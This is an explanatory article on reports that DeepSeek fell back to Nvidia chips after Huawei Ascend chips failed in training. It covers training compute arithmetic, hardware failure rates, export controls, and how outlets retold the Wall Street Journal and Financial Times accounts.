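# DeepSeek's reported return to Nvidia chips after Huawei chips fell short in training

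## Training chips, DeepSeek and the rules of two governments

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that develops large language models and publishes their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for anyone to download. It became known for models it trained on chips from the American company Nvidia. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its new flagship model on chips from Huawei and other Chinese vendors, found the results unacceptable, and turned to Nvidia chips for some of the training. The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since 2022, and the Chinese government urges companies to buy domestic ones, so the report bears on both governments' policies.

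The chips are accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors that specialise in the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs. Huawei uses the term NPUs and sells its accelerators under the name Ascend.

### Training and inference

A language model begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then shapes it into a useful assistant through methods such as fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Pre-training usually takes most of the computing used in training. For DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, it took about 96% of the training chip time, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

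A chip can work well for inference and still fail at training, because training uses more chips in a single job and is less tolerant of failures. For inference, an operator runs many separate copies of a finished model, each on a small group of chips. If one chip fails, the operator restarts that copy and the others keep running. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek served its models in units of 32 GPUs for reading a prompt and 144 for writing the answer. To train V3, DeepSeek ran 2,048 GPUs as a single job for almost two months.

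In each step of such a job, the chips first run a batch of text through the model to compute its predictions. They measure the error, then work backwards through the model to compute gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to each parameter would reduce the error. Finally they pool their gradients, adjust the parameters and start again. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from inside the company, reports that one step took about 20 seconds. At that pace, V3's 14.8 trillion tokens need more than 200,000 steps. The chips have to finish each step together, so one slow chip or broken link holds up the rest. Inference doesn't need gradients or the extra memory to store them.

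Long runs also give hardware more chances to fail. Zhao and colleagues describe dropped links, server crashes and memory errors that force a costly restart, and they note that failures become more likely as the cluster grows. They worry most about silent data corruption, a wrong result that no error check catches. Such an error might spoil an answer during inference, but during training it can pass into the parameters and damage everything the model learns afterwards.

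### Links and software

V3 is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. This reduces computation but increases communication, because the experts sit on different chips and each token's data must travel to its experts and back, layer after layer. The links between chips, called the interconnect, therefore matter nearly as much as the chips.

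DeepSeek found that communication between servers would take about as long as the computation. Its engineers wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that overlaps the two, so a chip computes on one portion of a batch while the data of another portion is in transit. They also changed the model to suit the network by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers.

Much of this work involved kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on an accelerator. Programs run on Nvidia chips through a software platform called CUDA and on Ascend chips through Huawei's equivalent, CANN. DeepSeek wrote its own communication kernels for V3, in part with low-level instructions that exist only on Nvidia GPUs. It also did most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers (FP8), which in theory doubles the speed of the usual 16-bit format. For this arithmetic, the Nvidia chip kept only about 14 bits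 of precision when adding long sums, and in one test the error reached nearly 2%. The engineers worked around this by moving partial sums to more precise registers after every 128 elements.

A team that moves to Ascend has to redo this kind of work and retest it on less mature software. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) notes that CANN appeared in 2019, twelve years after CUDA, and that developers often describe it as unstable and poorly documented, with frequent crashes. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to large customers to help convert their training code. When Blablová and Rahman wrote in mid-2025, many Chinese developers ran inference on Ascend chips and kept their scarce Nvidia chips for large training runs.

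### How long a training run takes

A simple rule gives the amount of arithmetic in a training run:

*training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

The 6 comes from counting multiplications and additions. In the forward pass, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, because the chips compute one set of gradients for the parameters and another for the data flowing between layers. For V3, the rule gives 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Zhao and colleagues, who also count the work of comparing tokens with one another, get 250 billion operations per token instead of the rule's 222 billion, which raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴.

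The time then follows:

*training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × MFU)*

Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into useful model computation. Slow kernels and waiting for data lower it. Zhao and colleagues measured 39% for V3 by the stricter of two counting methods and 44% by the other. At 39% MFU, with 2,048 chips that each peak at 989 trillion operations per second, pre-training would take an estimated 54 days. DeepSeek's reported 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training, spread over 2,048 GPUs, also come to 54 days.

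Halving the MFU would double the training time. A company can make up for slow chips or a low MFU by using more chips or training for more weeks, if it can get them. Instability is harder to compensate for, since the formula doesn't account for interruptions and each added chip is another possible point of failure. A report that training on some chip "failed" could mean that it was too slow or that it was unstable, and the two problems have different remedies.

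### DeepSeek and Nvidia

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund in 2015 and went on to found and run DeepSeek. By mid-2022 High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, then the world's most advanced AI chips. Only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, had that many. DeepSeek started in 2023 with access to these chips.

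DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and excluding all earlier research and trial runs. The company's network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over two thousand.

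R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture, followed on 20 January 2025. Within a week, DeepSeek's app topped the download chart in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day.

Some analysts doubted that DeepSeek had used only H800s. Nvidia could never legally sell the H100 in China, and CSIS notes that a company with H100s would have had good reason to hide them. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek held 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, a later chip for the Chinese market. But the analyst Ben Thompson argued that many of DeepSeek's techniques are most useful on chips with weak links between them, a limitation of the H800 but not the H100. The techniques are good evidence that V3 ran on H800s, though they don't show what other chips the company owned.

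Nvidia's engineers may have contributed to V3's efficiency. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), made that charge in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 28 January 2026, based on documents that Nvidia had given the committee. The documents cover Nvidia's activities in 2024, according to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, a Reuters story. Moolenaar wrote that Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek achieve major gains in training efficiency, which let the company get near-frontier performance from a deliberately weakened chip and so undercut the export rules. He said the Chinese military later adopted DeepSeek's models. He acknowledged that DeepSeek was on no American blacklist at the time and that Nvidia had treated it as an ordinary commercial partner.

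The letter says little about what the engineers did. To show the gains in training efficiency, Moolenaar quoted two phrases from Nvidia's records. One refers to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", and the other gives V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours. Both appear word for word in DeepSeek's technical report. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) attributes the first phrase to Nvidia, but Nvidia employees were probably quoting DeepSeek's account of its own work. Any proof of hands-on help must be in records that Moolenaar described but did not reproduce.

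In the statement that The Standard carried, Nvidia responded to the military charge but did not deny the help. It said that China has more than enough domestic chips for its armed forces and that it would make no sense for them to depend on American technology.

### American controls

The US export controls of October 2022 restricted only chips that exceeded thresholds for both total processing power and interconnect speed, so a chip below either threshold could still be sold to China. Nvidia reduced the interconnect speed of its chip but not the processing power, and sold it as the H800. Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not close the gap until October 2023. By then, Chinese companies had bought very large numbers of the weakened chips.

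Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, kept fast links but lost most of the arithmetic speed. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze H20 orders by requiring a licence. Three months later it assured Nvidia that shipments could resume (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In January 2026 it went further and allowed sales of the H200, a full-strength chip of the same generation as the H100, if exporters certified that the chips would not serve military users. Chips of the newer Blackwell generation, such as the B200, remained banned, though some may have reached Chinese companies through smuggling or subsidiaries abroad.

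Few H200s reached China at first, despite permission to sell them there. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that "very few" had shipped, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). A lack of licences did not cause the shortage. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the department had approved more than 879,000. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

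In June 2026 Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had held off on adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other companies to the Entity List because it wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Americans need a licence to ship goods or technology to companies on the list, and the department will probably refuse to grant one.

### Beijing's push for domestic chips

China's government wants its companies to depend less on Nvidia, and it has pressed harder for this as American rules have loosened. In August 2025, weeks after Washington reopened sales of the H20, Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid the chip. In September, China's internet regulator told large technology firms to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, the Financial Times reported. Beijing also resisted the H200 and let the first deliveries in only in August 2026, case by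 case, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Most of each buyer's American-licensed allowance, which James puts at up to 100,000 chips, still had to stay outside the mainland.

Domestic supply limits how far this policy can go. According to figures collected by Blablová and Rahman, Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while roughly a million Nvidia GPUs entered China legally. Less than half of the chips produced by SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, reportedly worked, compared with about 90% at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei aimed to double its output in 2025.

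By the end of 2026, both governments were pushing buyers toward domestic chips. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives because of new American restrictions, according to four people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story of 2 December.

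### The chips compared

The table lists the chips that matter for DeepSeek. The H800 figures come from Zhao and colleagues and from *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, the B200 and Ascend 910C figures from Blablová and Rahman, and the H20 and H200 figures from Nvidia's specifications. The figures for the Ascend 950, a newer series that is part of DeepSeek's plans for its next model, come from the roadmap Huawei presented in September 2025.

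| Chip | Maker | Peak speed, 16-bit (trillion operations per second) | Memory (GB) | Interconnect (GB/s) | Legal status in China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | Nvidia | 989 | 80 | 400 | US has barred exports since October 2023 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 148 | 96 | 900 | Needs a US licence; Beijing has discouraged purchases |
| H200 | Nvidia | 989 | 141 | 900 | Needs a US licence and Chinese import approval |
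| B200 | Nvidia | 2,250 | 192 | 1,800 | US bars exports |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 752 | 128 | 540 | Legal and encouraged; users risk US sanctions |
| Ascend 950 | Huawei | 1,000 (8-bit) | 128 or 144 | 2,000 | Same as the 910C |

With 2,048 chips at V3's MFU, the training-time formula implies that the pre-training that took 54 days on H800s would take about 24 on B200s and a full year on H20s, which explains why Chinese companies value the H20 mainly for inference. Huawei's 910C would need 71 days, a tolerable delay, but this estimate is too favorable. DeepSeek reached its 39% MFU with software tuned to Nvidia hardware and with FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The 910C lacks FP8 and does 8-bit arithmetic only on integers. Blablová and Rahman report that in DeepSeek's own tests, the 910C delivered about 60% of the performance of an H100, which has the same peak speed as the H800.

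## What the Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026

Raffaele Huang and Tracy Qu of the Wall Street Journal published their report online on Thursday, 15 January 2026, according to GovCon Wire's *US Rules Create Chip Bottleneck for China's AI Push*. The newspaper printed it two days later. The online headline was apparently "Chinese AI Developers Say They Can't Beat America Without Better Chips", which TLDR AI's *China US AI race, Nvidia's weakness, Thinking Machines exodus* (2026) listed the day after the report went online. A summary line in Ben's Bites' *Sources* describes Chinese companies competing with richer American ones for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. DeepSeek was not the report's main subject. Its trouble with Chinese chips takes up three sentences in the copy that JL reprinted on a blog as *Chinese AI Leaders Now Admit They Can't Surpass US Without Better Chips*.

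### The passage on DeepSeek

According to Huang and Qu, DeepSeek tried "less-advanced chips from Huawei and other domestic vendors" while developing its new flagship model in 2025. The results were "unacceptable", so the company turned to Nvidia chips for "some training workloads". It then made progress, and by mid-January it was preparing to introduce the model "in coming weeks".

The reporters attribute all of this to "people familiar with the development", without saying whether these people worked at DeepSeek, sold it hardware or heard the story second-hand. They don't quote the sources directly, and "unacceptable" is the reporters' own word for what the sources told them. They cite no document or measurement. The reprinted text includes no comment on the episode from DeepSeek, Huawei or Nvidia, and no statement that any of them declined to comment. The only remark from Nvidia is by its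 chief executive, Jensen Huang, about strong Chinese demand for the H200.

The release came later than the sources expected. DeepSeek-V4, probably the model they meant, came out fourteen weeks after the report, on 24 April, the same day Fortune (2026) covered it. AI companies often miss such dates, so the error is only weak evidence against the rest of the account.

The Financial Times had reported a similar claim in August 2025. According to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), the newspaper cited three sources in reporting that problems with Huawei's Ascend chips had pushed DeepSeek to train its R2 model on Nvidia chips and use Huawei's for inference. Both newspapers may have described the same episode, perhaps from some of the same sources, so their reports are not necessarily independent.

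### What the passage leaves open

Huang and Qu don't name the model, which could be R2, V4, or a project that began as one and ended as the other. They also don't name the chips. Huawei had more than one Ascend model on the market in 2025, and the "other domestic vendors" could be any of several companies. The reporters don't say how many chips were involved either, and a test on a few servers would be a very different finding from a failed run on thousands of chips.

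The phrase "some training workloads" could cover almost any share of the work. If DeepSeek moved only the pre-training of its new model to Nvidia chips, nearly all the computing probably moved with it, judging by V3. If it moved only the post-training, the share could have been a few percent. The phrase also leaves unclear whether DeepSeek kept using Chinese chips for the remaining stages.

The word "unacceptable" is just as broad. The chips might have been too slow, the runs might have crashed too often, or numerical errors might have produced a worse model. A company with a deadline could also have found the chips unacceptable even if they were usable in principle.

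Huang and Qu don't say how DeepSeek got the Nvidia chips. It may not have needed new ones, since it already had V3's H800s and High-Flyer's A100s. In mid-2025, Blablová and Rahman still counted DeepSeek among the Chinese developers that relied mainly on Nvidia, so "turned to" doesn't necessarily mean that DeepSeek had stopped using Nvidia chips and then returned to them.

DeepSeek could also have rented chips abroad. Huang and Qu write that people generally regard such deals as legal. Tencent had used data centres in Japan to access Blackwell chips, according to Asia Business Daily's *After Praising DeepSeek, Pessimism Grows in China*. A purchase of H200s is a less likely explanation. Liu, in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, cites a Reuters report that Beijing conditionally approved DeepSeek to buy some. The approval came in January 2026, too late for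 training done in 2025.

### How "smuggled" entered the story

The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly had to fall back on Nvidia chips for new model* added that the Nvidia chips were "allegedly smuggled". It cited only the Journal. The word "smuggled" does not appear in JL's reprint, Asia Business Daily's summary or MEXC's *Top China AI researchers say the tech gap with the U.S. is* (2026), a close paraphrase of the Journal's article on a cryptocurrency exchange's website.

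| Account | Results on Chinese chips | Use of Nvidia chips | Origin of the Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, as reprinted by JL | "unacceptable" | "some training workloads" | Not stated |
| The Decoder | "weren't good enough" | "some training tasks" | "allegedly smuggled" |
| Asia Business Daily | Not satisfactory | "certain tasks" | Not stated |
| MEXC | "fell short" | "some work" | Not stated |

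A blogger's copy is weaker evidence than the Journal's own page, and another version of the article may have been worded differently. But the paraphrase on MEXC follows the article nearly point by point, and its writer is unlikely to have left out an allegation of smuggling. The Decoder probably took the reference to smuggling from another story. In December 2025, The Information had reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop a model, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025).

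The addition merges two claims with different sources. A reader of The Decoder would conclude that the Journal's sources had described smuggling and count the Journal as a second source for The Information's allegation. Judging by the reprint, the Journal reported only that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips, which the company could have done legally.

Other retellings left out the DeepSeek episode. GovCon Wire mentioned DeepSeek only for its efficient training methods. *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*, from Tom's Hardware, covered the plans to rent Rubin chips.

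### The argument about a chip bottleneck

Huang and Qu used the episode as one example in arguing that Chinese developers are unlikely to catch up with American ones soon, because they can't get enough good chips. When Nvidia introduced Rubin in January, it named several American customers but no Chinese AI developers, because of the export controls. Chinese companies had begun talks about renting Rubin chips in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, but such deals usually leave them with fewer chips and more inconvenience than their American competitors.

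Renting is especially limiting for training. Tom's Hardware notes that renters share capacity, may have to queue for it and have limited freedom to customise the systems. If no cloud provider can offer enough similar chips for one large run, a company has to train a smaller model or wait.

China can't easily make up the difference at home. Washington keeps the best chipmaking technology out of the country, so domestic factories have to expand with less advanced machines. Chinese chip designers also can't have Samsung or TSMC produce many advanced chips for them. Yao Shunyu, who had recently left OpenAI to lead Tencent's AI work, called manufacturing capacity "the primary bottleneck". Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge, told Liu that Chinese AI developers "can't get the volume."

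Yao and Triolo were talking about how many chips China can make, but the Journal's sources attributed DeepSeek's trouble to how well the chips worked. A developer can have either problem without the other. Because the sources blamed the trial's results rather than a shortage of chips, the episode isn't an example of Yao's bottleneck. It fits better with the article's statement that a wide performance gap remains between Chinese chips and the best American ones.

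The article also cites a UBS estimate that China's leading internet companies made about $57 billion in combined capital expenditures in 2025, much of it for AI. This was roughly a tenth of what their American peers spent, and Tom's Hardware notes that Meta alone spent more than $70 billion. The gap could reflect a shortage of chips as well as a shortage of money, since companies that can't buy the chips they want will also spend less.

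Washington's decision to allow sales of the H200 did not change the reporters' conclusion. People at Chinese technology companies told them that the chip, two generations behind Rubin, was no longer sufficient for training the most advanced models. The complaint makes sense as one about competition, because a company with H200s needs more chips or more time than an American rival with newer ones. Such training is still possible on the H200, since DeepSeek had trained V3 on the weaker H800. Beijing had also not yet approved the purchases, and officials had told some companies to buy H200s only for "necessary" uses, such as advanced research.

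### The remarks at the Beijing conference

Much of the article's pessimism came from AGI-Next, a conference that Tsinghua University hosted in Beijing the weekend before publication. Someone asked Justin Lin, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, how likely a Chinese company was to overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Huang and Qu give his answer as 20% or less and call it an "on-the-spot guess". Liu gives a fuller version, in which Lin put the chance below 20% and added that even 20% was very optimistic. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) attributes the figure to researchers from several companies, which gives one man's guess too much weight.

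Lin's reason was that American labs have ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese labs and devote a massive amount of it to research on their next models, according to eWeek. Alibaba used most of its computing power to meet its customers' daily demand. A lab that uses most of its chips for inference has few left for the experiments that precede a large training run.

Tang Jie, the founder of the AI company Zhipu, said the gap with the United States may be widening. According to eWeek, he argued that American companies have many unreleased models, so comparisons of public models understate their lead. He thought greater computing power and capital probably supported those unreleased models. Huang and Qu left out the unreleased models, and in their article Tang's remark seems to be mainly about chips. JL's introduction to the reprint distorts the remark further by removing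 Tang's "may be" and joining his sentence to Yao's remark about manufacturing, as if one person had said both.

Yao was more hopeful than his quotation in the Journal suggests. He told the conference that the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese, and pointed to China's success with electric cars. He wanted chipmaking to improve, companies to adopt more AI, and researchers to take more risks. According to Liu, Yao described the ability to create new paradigms as "in some sense, the one key problem China still needs to solve".

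One analyst suggested that the speakers may have been lobbying Beijing to allow purchases of Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). The timing fits, since companies were waiting for approval to buy the H200. But Tang also had a reason to sound confident, because Zhipu had sold shares to the public in Hong Kong that same month. Lin's account of overstretched computing is also consistent with the UBS figures, which don't depend on his motives.

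### The article's evidence on the other side

Huang and Qu also reported signs that Chinese companies were catching up. The research group Epoch AI found that models from DeepSeek and Alibaba had come within as little as four months of the best American ones, compared with an average gap of seven months in recent years. The four-month figure is a best case and the seven-month figure is an average, so the improvement may be smaller than the two numbers suggest. The finding is also compatible with Tang's warning, because Epoch AI compared released models and Tang was worried about unreleased ones.

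DeepSeek was looking for ways to need fewer chips. In January it published two papers, one on an architecture for training larger models on fewer chips and the other on a memory design that makes models run more efficiently. Investors seemed less worried than the conference speakers. Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, raised more than $1 billion between them when they went public that month.

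Zhipu provided the most direct counterexample to DeepSeek's experience. On 14 January, the day before the Journal's report, it released GLM-Image, an open-source image generator that it had trained entirely on Ascend chips with Huawei's machine-learning framework, according to Trivium China's *Zhipu debuts image model trained fully on Huawei chips* (2026). The model did well on benchmarks against other leading image generators, showing that at least one Chinese company could train a competitive model entirely on Huawei hardware. But image generators are usually much smaller than flagship language models such as V3, so Zhipu's success doesn't contradict the claim that the chips failed DeepSeek on a larger job.

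## The failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips in 2025

On 14 August 2025, five months before the Journal's article, the Financial Times reported, citing three unnamed people, that DeepSeek had failed to train R2, the planned successor to its reasoning model R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips. The sources said Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend instead of Nvidia chips after R1 came out in January. DeepSeek then "encountered persistent technical issues" while training R2, according to the Financial Times, as quoted by insideHPC. Huawei sent engineers to help on site, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run. It moved the training to Nvidia chips and kept the Ascend chips for inference.

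*DeepSeek's launch of new AI model delayed by Huawei chip issues* (Mishra, 2025), the Reuters notice, only summarises the Financial Times's report, so it is not a second source for the finding. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025) mistakenly credits the three sources to Reuters. It also dates the officials' request to after the American ban on H20 sales in April. That would have left DeepSeek less time before its planned May launch than V3's pre-training alone had taken, so the Financial Times's order of events is more plausible.

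The consultancy SemiAnalysis provides some support for this account. Its September 2025 article *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) said that using Huawei chips had delayed training of DeepSeek's next model. It added that SemiAnalysis had already said so in *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025), which came out six weeks before the Financial Times report. The consultancy therefore didn't take the claim from the newspaper, though both may have heard it from the same people.

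### Other explanations for the delay

A source familiar with the project told the Financial Times that problems with Ascend chips were a primary reason R2 missed its May launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model on Huawei*. Another source also blamed slow data labelling, according to Fudzilla. Labelling means writing or grading example answers, and developers need such data mainly for post-training. If both sources were right, R2 had problems at more than one stage, and working chips alone might not have been enough to release it in May.

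Export controls are a third explanation. TechNode's *DeepSeek AI model faces delays amid US chip export restrictions* (2025), citing The Information, attributed the delay to a shortage of H20s. But The Information's own summary of its article says only that the shortage might keep Chinese customers from adopting R2 as quickly and widely as R1. A shortage of chips for running R2 doesn't explain a delay in training it.

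TechNode also relayed that Liang was dissatisfied with R2's performance in June, so DeepSeek may have had a partly trained version by then. If that version was trained on Nvidia chips, DeepSeek would have switched away from Ascend well before the Financial Times reported it.

### How unstable chips damage a training run

The Financial Times's sources said Huawei's chips had poor stability, slower links between chips and inferior software. Tom's Hardware presents these as the problems DeepSeek met with R2. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* presents them as industry sources' view of Chinese chips in general, which is closer to the wording insideHPC quotes. These weaknesses are therefore likely but unconfirmed causes of R2's failure.

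Huawei's chips had drawn similar complaints in 2024, when a Chinese engineer reported frequent crashes and one of Huawei's own researchers criticized CANN, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Complaints Mount" Huawei AI Chip... Can It Become an 'NVIDIA Alternative'?*.

In a synchronised training job, one failed chip can stop all the others, according to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting pre-training speed. To avoid starting over, the job regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and everything else it needs to resume. After a failure, the job returns to the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then.

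Suppose that each chip fails on average once in five years, or 43,800 hours. A cluster of 10,000 such chips has a failure every 4.4 hours. If the job saves a checkpoint every hour, each failure destroys half an hour of work on average. The restart takes time as well. *FFTrainer* (2025), which proposes a faster recovery method, cites a figure of 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes, merely to set up communication again among 2,048 GPUs. Only then can the chips load the checkpoint. If the whole restart takes 20 minutes, the loss is:

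*share of time lost ≈ (half the checkpoint interval + restart time) ÷ time between failures = (30 + 20) ÷ 263 minutes ≈ 19%*

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the lost work, but copying so much data out of the chips' memory interrupts the computation.

Five years between failures is a realistic figure for Nvidia's chips. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the job stopped 466 times in 54 days, or once per chip every 5.2 years, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives 419 interruptions, or one per chip every 5.8 years. Hardware caused 78% of the failures, so the chips and their servers failed somewhat less often than this.

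No comparable figure is public for DeepSeek's Ascend chips. If each chip failed once a year on average, a cluster of 10,000 would have a failure every 53 minutes, and a training job that saved a checkpoint every hour would often stop before reaching the next one. A cluster of 2,048, the size DeepSeek used for V3, would have a failure every 4.3 hours. Reliability could conceivably differ in this way between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips, since it varies even among Nvidia's own. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a finding that the H100 runs twice as long between failures as the older A100.

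Developers can finish training a model despite very frequent failures. Meta completed and released OPT-175B, an earlier language model, even though it spent 56% of the training time dealing with failures, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If DeepSeek never finished a run on Ascend, crashes were probably not the only reason. The chips may have produced wrong results, which a restart doesn't fix, or the company may have decided the run was too slow to continue when it had Nvidia chips available.

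### How slow links and weak software damage it

Slow links leave chips idle while they wait for data. When DeepSeek trained V3, its DualPipe schedule hid this delay by overlapping communication between servers with computation, which worked because the two took about equally long. With perfect overlap, each step takes as long as the slower of the two. If the links ran at half the speed, communication would take twice as long as computation, so each step would take up to twice as long and model FLOPs utilization (MFU) could fall from 39% to about 20%. DeepSeek could redesign the model to communicate less, but that might reduce its quality.

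Network faults also slow training. *TrainMover* cites a finding that congestion or failed switches slow 40–50% of large training jobs, by an average of 15–35%.

The complaint about slow links is odd because the Ascend 910C's links are rated faster than those of the H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3. The sources may have been comparing the 910C with better Nvidia chips, or referring to the older 910B or the network between servers. Or the links may have been slower in practice than their rated speed.

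Weak software can make a training run slower and less stable. An unoptimised kernel wastes arithmetic capacity, and a bug in the communication software can turn a small fault into a long stoppage. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a bug in Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, that kept the library from passing on errors when a network card failed, so the job hung instead of crashing. A hang is harder to detect than a crash and can leave a whole cluster idle until someone notices. Such failures are likely to happen more often with CANN than with Nvidia's software, which thousands of companies have tested.

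Software faults are also hard to distinguish from research mistakes. When a new model stops improving during training, the cause could be the data, the training settings, a kernel that computes slightly wrong gradients or a defective chip. DeepSeek's engineers could rely on their Nvidia kernels because those had already worked for V3, but on Ascend they had to consider all of these causes at once. The surest check would have been to repeat part of the run on Nvidia chips.

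Huawei's engineers should have been able to help most with software, since they had access to CANN's developers. They still did not achieve a successful training run, which suggests that DeepSeek's inexperience with the platform was not the main obstacle.

### Replies from Ritwik Gupta and Huawei

Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said in the Financial Times article that Huawei was having "growing pains" with Ascend for training. He did not dispute that R2's training had failed, but he expected leading models to train on Huawei chips eventually and called it "a matter of time". He also thought the delay could hurt DeepSeek because users can easily switch models. He said Alibaba's Qwen3 had already adopted DeepSeek's main ideas.

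Gupta's forecast has partly held up. In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported progress in post-training on Ascend but said that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training. By October, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) described Huawei's software as mature. DeepSeek had by then released Ascend versions of several of its software libraries, which suggests that the improvement took work from customers as well as from Huawei.

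Huawei seems not to have responded publicly to the account of R2. insideHPC, Tom's Hardware, The Decoder and SiliconANGLE all covered the story without a comment from the company. Its claims from the time concern raw performance. In July 2025 Huawei presented CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips, and said it exceeded Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 in total computing speed, memory and bandwidth, according to SiliconANGLE. Huawei made up for weaker chips by using more than five times as many as the 72 GPUs in Nvidia's system, and its system used much more power. None of these figures measures how long a training job can run without a failure.

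A year earlier, Zhang Ping'an, head of Huawei's cloud business, had said that China could lead in AI despite its limited access to the best hardware, according to Capacity Media's *Huawei's Nvidia alternative AI chips face speed and stability issues*. He was describing a national strategy and did not promise that Huawei's Ascend chips were ready to train a flagship model.

### DeepSeek-V3.1 and its number format

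The Financial Times wrote that R2 could appear within weeks. Instead, DeepSeek released V3.1 on 21 August 2025 and V4 the following April. It had not released a model called R2 by then.

V3.1 made a separate reasoning model less necessary. Goldman (2025) explains in *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5* that DeepSeek had previously sold quick answers and step-by-step reasoning as two models, V3 and R1, and that V3.1 offered both in one. In its description of the model, DeepSeek reported that V3.1's reasoning mode answered about as well as the latest R1, and faster. DeepSeek may therefore have dropped the name R2 without abandoning the work.

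V3.1 is probably not R2 under another name. DeepSeek started from V3's pre-trained parameters and trained them on a further 839 billion tokens of long documents. That is less than 6% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train V3, so the release doesn't show that DeepSeek had found a way to pre-train a new model, whether on Huawei's chips or others.

The release drew attention mainly for a number format, UE8M0. DeepSeek wrote in a comment under its WeChat announcement that the format "is designed for the upcoming next-generation domestic chips", as translated in Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring*.

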